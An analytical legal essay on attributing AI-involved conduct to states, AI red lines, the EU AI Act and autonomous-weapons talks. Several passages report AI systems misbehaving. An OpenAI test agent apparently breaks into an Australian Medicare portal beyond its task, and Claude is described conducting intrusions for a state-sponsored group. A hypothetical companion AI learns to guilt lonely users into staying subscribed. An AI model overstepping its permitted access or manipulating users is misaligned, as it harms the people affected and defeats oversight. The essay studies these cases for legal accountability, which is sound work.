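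Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. This is technical attribution, which uses evidence such as accounts, methods and infrastructure to identify who carried out an operation. A government that repeats the finding in public makes a political attribution. Legal attribution also requires showing that the operators' conduct counts as the state's own under international law, and the label "state-sponsored" does not establish that.

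Anthropic did not describe the group's legal relationship with the Chinese state, and it had little reason to, since it could ban the accounts without knowing. If the group was a unit of an intelligence agency, its intrusions were China's acts and no control test is needed. If it was a contractor working from an official list of targets, the instructions would be enough to attribute the intrusions to China. If it was a private business that took government money and chose its own victims, the intrusions would probably not be attributable to China under the ICJ's test.

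Even if the intrusions had been legally attributed to a state, a claimant would still have needed to identify an obligation that they violated, because international law does not clearly forbid espionage as such. An AI red line against autonomous intrusion could provide such an obligation.

The campaign also suggests how AI might change the evidence of control. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In a militia company, any of a hundred people might shoot a prisoner for their own reasons, but here a few people made nearly all the human decisions. If a state official had made them, it would be fairly easy to argue that the state had effective control.

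On the other hand, the approvals were quick. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. A court would have to decide whether someone who approved a plan so quickly had control over what followed. Germany's view that a state need not follow the technical details would help a claimant. So would the provider's logs, which have no real equivalent in a massacre case. But a group running its own model on its own computers would leave no such records with an outsider.

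### How the law reaches an AI system

Article 8 covers the conduct of "a person or group of persons", and an AI system is neither in law. Rohit Gupta argues in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that the International Law Commission's articles assume human conduct throughout, including where they mention organs and entities. On this view, a court deciding whether a state is responsible for what an AI system does would ask whether the state instructed, directed or controlled the people who deploy and use it. Neither the ICJ's test nor the ICTY's addresses how much control those people had over the software.

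Not everyone accepts this. Gupta reports that Jaemin Lee considers the question unsettled until lawyers decide how to classify AI systems, and thinks the words "entity" and "organ" could include them. In *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022), Magda Pacholska proposes that if armies ever field weapons that can rewrite their own operating rules, it might be fairer to treat them as agents of the state, much like its organs. The state would then be responsible for whatever the weapons did, as it is for soldiers who disobey orders. Gupta replies that nothing in current law supports this, and notes that Pacholska herself treats it as a suggestion for future law.

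Those who look to the human decision also disagree. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* addresses attribution when armed forces use AI. By Gupta's account, Boutin attributes a system's conduct to the state through the commander who deployed it, but not when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate, because the causal link is too weak. Paola Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether a weapon's "action" can be an act in law at all. Gupta reports that Gaeta would extend attribution to such cases, since a state official still chose to deploy the system. Gupta objects that Boutin relies on causation, which is not a basis for attribution in the Commission's scheme.

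Much of this dispute seems to be about primary rules. Suppose an army officer launches an AI agent to map an enemy's network, and it shuts down a hospital's computers instead. The launch is the state's act on any of these views, but whether the state has broken the law depends on what the law forbids. A rule against using AI systems that disable hospitals would cover the launch, while a rule against deliberately attacking hospitals might not. For cyber operations, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly treats deployment itself as the act that triggers state responsibility. This approach achieves most of what Pacholska wants without calling software an official.

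### Who runs the system

The simplest case is a state organ, such as a military cyber command or an intelligence agency, that runs an AI system. No control test is necessary here. A state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that involve AI, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid. The state would be responsible even though the officer acted without authorisation.

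Under Article 5 of the Commission's articles, a private company's conduct is also attributable to the state if domestic law gives the company some governmental authority and it acts in that capacity. Chen and colleagues mention security firms hired for national cyber defence and internet providers that must carry out surveillance. If such a firm used an AI agent to break into a foreign network while defending its own country's systems, the state would be responsible for the intrusion even if the firm had exceeded its authority. Article 5 would not cover the firm's commercial work, such as training a model to sell, because this is not normally an exercise of governmental authority, even if the government considers the model important.

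Many AI companies with government backing will fall outside both categories. They receive grants, cheap electricity, computing power or large contracts, but their staff are not officials. Their conduct is attributable to the state only under Article 8 or one of the rarer rules, and funding alone does not satisfy Article 8.

Sometimes no state is behind the conduct. In June 2026 OpenAI set an agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines in an internal test. According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), on 18 June the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and gained enough access to write files to its server. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August and emailed the responsible agency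 about it on 10 September. It said its models had taken "actions we did not intend", and it later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Neither test would make this breach an act of the United States. OpenAI is an American company, but a company's nationality does not make its conduct attributable to a state, and no government seems to have asked for the test or helped to plan it. If an American intelligence agency had run the same agent on the same task, the intrusion would have been attributable to the United States under the rule on state organs. Australia would then have had a possible claim against the United States, even though the conduct on its servers would have been the same.

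For now, domestic law matters most. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), pointed out that an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed the agent had intention or knowledge, which Hattie expected to be very difficult. State responsibility is less demanding because it does not usually require intent. Civil claims are also possible. Business and Human Rights Centre's *USA* reports that California has sued OpenAI over alleged risks to the public from its agents.

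*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" for cyber operations that AI initiates, because rules for online platforms do not cover states and the laws of war assume human operators. This claim seems overstated where a state organ deploys the system, since the ordinary rules apply to the people who deployed it. It is more accurate for incidents like the Medicare breach, at least between states.

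### An invented example: the laboratory

The two tests produce different results when a state is closely involved with a company but not with the forbidden act. No such case has arisen, so the following example is hypothetical.

A treaty forbids its parties to train AI systems designed to copy themselves onto other people's computers, but has no special rule on attribution. One party's government pays four-fifths of a private laboratory's budget, lends it a computing centre and has officials on the committee that plans its research each year. The laboratory's director, afraid of falling behind a foreign rival, starts a forbidden training run that was not in the plan. No official ordered it or knew about it. Another party to the treaty brings a claim against the government before a body with jurisdiction.

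The claimant might first argue complete dependence, which would make everything the laboratory did an act of the state. The laboratory could not train large models without the government's money and computers, but the Bosnian Serb army's similar reliance on Yugoslavia was not enough to establish complete dependence. One unauthorised run would not prove the laboratory independent, since soldiers sometimes disobey orders too. But a laboratory with its own board, some outside income and a director who sets priorities is unlikely to count as an instrument of the government.

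The claim would probably fail under Article 8. The claimant's best argument would be direction. Chen and colleagues report a view of direction as continuing guidance short of express orders, and these officials guided the laboratory every year. But their guidance concerned the programme, and the forbidden run was a separate operation that the committee had never discussed. The officials could also have cut off the computing power at any time, but unused control was not enough in *Nicaragua*.

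Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

| What the officials did | The ICJ's reading of Article 8 | Overall control, if it applied to laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the laboratory and nothing more | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| Helped plan the programme, unaware of the forbidden run | Probably not attributable | Attributable |
| Ran a permitted training run, which staff turned into the forbidden one against orders | Probably attributable | Attributable |
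| Told the laboratory to carry out the forbidden run | Attributable | Attributable |

The right-hand column extends overall control beyond organised armed groups, the only groups to which *Tadić* applied it. No court has taken that step. A court that applied *Tadić* as it stands would look for specific instructions or later public approval and, finding neither, rule for the government. It might be even stricter than the ICJ in the case where staff disobeyed the officials running the project.

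There is a reasonable argument for extending the test. The *Tadić* judges relied on hierarchy, and a company's staff usually follow their managers at least as reliably as militiamen follow their commanders. Eatwell criticises effective control in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* because it lets states avoid direct responsibility by keeping proxies at arm's length. A government that wanted a forbidden AI system could do the same with a laboratory by setting an ambitious target and deliberately not asking how the director planned to reach it.

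The argument against extending *Tadić* to laboratories is that governments help plan much ordinary research. Ministries sit on university funding boards and agree work programmes with defence contractors. If funding and joint planning were enough, a state could be responsible for anything these bodies did in breach of a treaty. A state that helps plan a militia's offensive knows that people will die in it, but a state that helps plan a research programme may have no reason to expect anything unlawful. The arbitrators who rejected claims about state-owned companies also wanted a link between the state and the particular act. A court that extended *Tadić* in this way would be making new law with very little practice to support it, so states that want this result would do better to write it into the treaty.

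The government's later behaviour could matter more than its planning. Under Article 11 of the Commission's articles, private conduct counts as a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it as such. Chen and colleagues say this requires a clear statement at the highest level, and that approving of the conduct or benefiting from it is not enough. Ireland's published position is looser and suggests that support, approval or acquiescence may show adoption. If the president announced the forbidden system as a national achievement and ordered its use, the run would probably become the state's act on either view, but the case would be harder if the government quietly kept the system.

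A duty to prevent would be much easier to use if the treaty contained one. The government had more influence over the laboratory than anyone else, and it could have inspected the computing centre, limited the director's access or threatened to withdraw funding. Earlier warnings by staff might show that officials should have known of the risk. Causation could also be easier to prove than it was for Srebrenica, because a government that owns the computers can switch them off.

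Without such a clause, the claimant would have to rely on more general duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that threatens the right to life, including its licensing, operation, security and supervision. A government with no rules for laboratories might breach that duty before anyone was hurt. Gupta also considers a state's duty to prevent harm across its borders, but points out that lawyers largely define such harm by its physical consequences. A state could also argue that it did its best or could not foresee what an opaque system would do. A claim under that duty would be especially weak if the training run had not yet harmed anyone abroad, even if the treaty banned the run because waiting for harm would be too late.

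## AI red lines before several tribunals: where readings could divide

The laboratory example assumed a treaty with a clear prohibition and a body that could hear the claim. Few real attempts to set AI red lines have both.

### What exists in late 2026

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who interprets it? | Can a court hear a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, companies and public authorities | National regulators and the European Commission | Yes, with the European Court of Justice as final interpreter |
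| Council of Europe AI convention | Not yet in force | Each party, and a conference of the parties | It creates no court of its own |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | Each state | No, though courts can apply the existing laws of war |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | No, it is a campaign | Nobody yet | No |

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited a list of practices, including harmful manipulation, since 2 February 2025. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has also issued non-binding guidelines, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. A company that disputes a fine can go to a national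 court, which can ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret the Act. The answer binds courts throughout the EU, so the AI Act has a final interpreter, which the ICJ and the ICTY lacked.

The newest prohibition, on "nudification" apps, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). National authorities enforce the ban. A week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

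Even this ban seems to involve some balancing. The political deal behind it also covered systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). An AI red line is supposed to hold without weighing benefits against harms, but a regulator can hardly decide which safeguards are reasonable without considering what they cost and how much abuse they would stop.

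The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) belongs, has a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The treaty does not list forbidden uses and leaves each party to consider whether it needs any bans.

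Three signatories have chosen different ways to deal with private companies under this treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The treaty allows such choices, so they don't reflect conflicting interpretations, but a company could still face different duties under the same treaty in each place.

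The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Government experts adopted a report on such weapons on 4 September 2026, and in November the treaty's members had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions".

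### Human control over weapons

The requirement of human control became weaker and vaguer during the talks on autonomous weapons. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts' *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described such control as "needed" to ensure that the weapons' use complied with international law. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that this wording did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a ban.

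By September 2026 the phrase was "control and human judgment", which no longer explicitly requires that a human have the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both "control" and "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but told the meeting it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

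Other governments gave different readings. A few hours before the experts adopted their report, Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control over a weapon. The following week, Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

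Suppose states eventually make the September wording binding, and one of them makes it a crime to use an autonomous weapon without control and human judgment. Its army sends drones to destroy missile launchers in a rural district. A colonel approves the type of target, the area and a six-hour limit, and can recall the drones at any time, but nobody checks individual targets. In the fourth hour, a drone mistakes a lorry carrying water pipes for a launcher and kills nine people.

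A weapons reviewer would have examined the drones before the army used them. The reviewer would be a lawyer or engineer in the defence ministry, since the AI Act does not cover purely military systems. They would judge from trial results, technical limits and the off switch whether this type of weapon can be kept under control. The 2025 draft listed limits on target types, duration and area among the ways to ensure control, so the reviewer could reasonably approve the drones.

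A human rights court would ask whether the state did enough to protect the people in that district on that day. It might find that one approval in the morning was inadequate because the army knew lorries used the road at noon. If the army withheld the drones' records, the court could draw inferences against the state, as the ECtHR did against Russia over flight MH17. If the state lost, it would have to compensate the families.

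A criminal court deciding whether to send the colonel to prison would need proof of what he knew, and it would probably resolve real doubt about the law in his favour. The Rome Statute requires the ICC to read the definitions of crimes strictly and to give the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. If the treaty did not settle whether a commander may approve a whole category of targets at once, the court might well acquit.

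The colonel's lawyer would have a good argument from the drafting history. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two countries removed a provision requiring humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The lawyer could argue that states had considered and rejected this duty. The human rights court might care less about the deletion, because it would be applying the right to life under a different treaty.

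The army might also dispute whether the ECtHR should use the weapons treaty at all. Human Rights Watch had welcomed a reference to "applicable international law" because the phrase included human rights law, but IANS reports that the final text narrowed the framework to the laws of war. The court could still apply its own convention, but it would have less reason to treat "control and human judgment" as a human rights standard.

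All three decisions can be correct. A weapon can allow good control even if an army fails to exercise it, and that failure need not make a particular officer a criminal. The danger is that one body presents its answer as the general meaning of the phrase, as the *Tadić* judges did with overall control. If the criminal court wrote that a single approval *is* control and human judgment, the army would cite that sentence in the families' case and at every later weapons review.

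In the drone case, the criminal court would probably be the hardest to persuade, whereas in the Bosnian cases the criminal tribunal applied the looser test. The looser test in *Tadić* gave victims more protection, and the prosecutor still had to prove what the accused had done. In the drone case, the disputed phrase would define the crime itself. The consequences of finding the phrase satisfied are therefore a safer guide to how a court would read it than the type of court.

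### A ban on manipulation

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the conditions of the AI Act's ban on manipulation. A system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

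Suppose a company sells an AI companion and trains it to keep customers subscribed. Nobody instructs it to manipulate anyone, but in training it learns to tell lonely users who try to cancel that it will suffer without them. Many stay, and one borrows €20,000 to keep buying it gifts.

A regulator could build its case by using the company's data to compare what lonely users and other users spend, and by testing the chatbot itself. It could act on likely harm without waiting for more people to go into debt. The company would reply that nobody did anything "purposefully". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a privacy think tank's analysis, argues that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. That seems the better reading, because the word "effect" would add little if the regulator always had to prove a purpose. But a court could reasonably decide that "purposefully"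 limits which techniques count, and that "effect" matters only once a regulator has found such a technique.

A prosecutor who charged the company's manager with fraud would normally need to show that the manager meant to deceive someone. Statistics about thousands of users would not prove that, and the manager might never have read the conversations. The manager could therefore be acquitted even if the company received a large fine.

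The ECtHR could not hear a claim against the company, because only states can be defendants there. The user would have to argue that the state had failed to protect people adequately. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the court found against Sweden because Swedish law gave no effective remedy to a girl whose stepfather had tried to film her naked. A similar claim might succeed against a government that never set up a regulator to enforce the AI Act, and the court could decide it without defining manipulation in much detail.

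This example is less worrying than the one about drones because the three bodies would mostly apply different laws, and the European Court of Justice could settle any disagreement among national authorities over the word "purposefully". That could take years, though, and the ruling would not bind courts outside the EU that had to interpret a similar ban.

### How far the analogy holds

The conditions that produced the split over control also exist for AI red lines. Several bodies may use the same words for different purposes, and outside the EU none of them has final authority over what the words mean. The number of forums is growing. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes work on military AI in the UN General Assembly and Security Council and at a separate series of international summits. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that UN discussions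 in 2026 added another forum. Any of these forums could produce its own text on human control.

The ICJ and the ICTY disagreed about who was responsible for conduct that everyone agreed was forbidden. A dispute over an AI red line would usually be about whether the conduct was forbidden at all. Such a dispute should spread to fewer areas of law, because rules of attribution apply to nearly every treaty, while a definition of manipulation in the AI Act governs only that law unless another court borrows it. But it could be more serious where it arises, because a developer could use a narrow reading of a red line to argue that a dangerous system was lawful, while nobody could use the difference between effective and overall control to argue that the killings at Srebrenica were lawful.

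Many AI rules also have no court to interpret them. The judges in The Hague published their reasons and could answer each other, and Turkey and Russia at least stated their readings in public. But a government that decides one approval in the morning is enough control over a drone can deploy it, and other governments may never learn how it interpreted the rule. Disagreements over AI rules will therefore probably be less orderly than the analogy with two courts suggests.

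Exchanges between courts can also be slow. The ICJ announced its test in 1986 and did not answer the ICTY's criticism of it until 2007. The drones in the example would be obsolete long before a comparable exchange ended. Legislators can be faster when they agree. An international outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok began early in 2026, negotiators reached a provisional deal on the nudification ban in May, and the ban applied by December. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without adopting a binding rule, so speed seems to depend mostly on whether powerful states want one.

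A more basic difference is that some red lines may fail with a single breach. The Bosnian litigation was slow and unsatisfying, but courts could still establish facts and send people to prison after the war. A judgment about an AI system that had copied itself across the internet, or about an AI-ordered nuclear launch, might come too late to be of any use. This objection is decisive for the most catastrophic red lines, where inspection and technical safeguards matter far more than how a tribunal later reads the words. It is much weaker for the bans on nudification and manipulation, where each breach can badly hurt someone but regulators can learn from the first case how to prevent others.

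A developer that faces two readings of a ban can obey both by following the stricter one, so tribunals are unlikely to give it incompatible orders. The main risk is that developers will follow the looser reading because the body with the stricter one cannot punish them.

### Drafting choices

Treaty drafters could define a term separately for each purpose it serves. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons might specify what control means for a weapons review, what a state must do during an operation, and what a commander must have known to be guilty of a crime. The courts in The Hague had to work out a similar division themselves.

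One objection to detailed definitions is that states often agree on a phrase because it is vague. If the experts had tried to define control for three purposes in September, they might have adopted no report at all. Detailed definitions can also become outdated. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dealt with part of this problem by recording agreed understandings before the report's adoption. One was that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. Another was that a "specific group of targets" means targets that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system chooses its own targets. The imaginary drones would therefore clearly count as autonomous weapons. Such understandings are useful and take fairly little effort, but they carry less weight than treaty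 text, and Turkey read out its own list minutes later.

Another way to avoid disputes about control is to prohibit something easier to observe. The ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, again argued for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. A court could apply this rule without a theory of human control, but it would still have to decide what counts as targeting people. The drone in the example attacked what it had classified as a launcher, so the ban might not cover the strike, even though it killed nine people.

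Drafters could also add duties that apply even when a violation can't be attributed to the state. The 2025 draft on autonomous weapons required states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. The objection is that "appropriate" turns an absolute ban into a question of reasonable effort, and a government may accept the mild embarrassment of failing to prevent a breach rather than make the effort to prevent it. Bosnia's experience suggests the penalty can be very light. The duty therefore works best when it is added to the ban and a state can breach it as soon as it ignores a serious risk.

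Shared fact-finding would help too, as it did between the ICJ and the ICTY. For AI, an independent body could obtain a system's logs, test the system and give the same findings to every court and regulator. The weapons talks have moved away from this approach. The 2025 draft called only for internal investigations, and in September negotiators dropped references to traceability and explainability, which would have helped investigators reconstruct how a system chose its target. Turkey insisted that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data.

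Governments and companies have real secrets to protect, and a published test of a dangerous system could teach others how to build one. Giving a shared investigator confidential access would solve much of this problem. The investigator's mistakes could also spread to every court that relied on its findings, though letting the parties challenge those findings would help. Neither measure would persuade a state to cooperate if it does not want outsiders to know how its weapons work.

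The most direct remedy is to name a final interpreter. Parties to the Genocide Convention can bring disputes about it to the ICJ, and an AI treaty could contain a similar clause. Other courts could still read the same words differently, but states would know which reading decided disputes between them. Such a clause could keep out the states the treaty most needs. The United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that only arranged further discussion. The United States feared it was a step towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. States that want a court could write a treaty without these two countries, but the court's rulings would not bind either of them.
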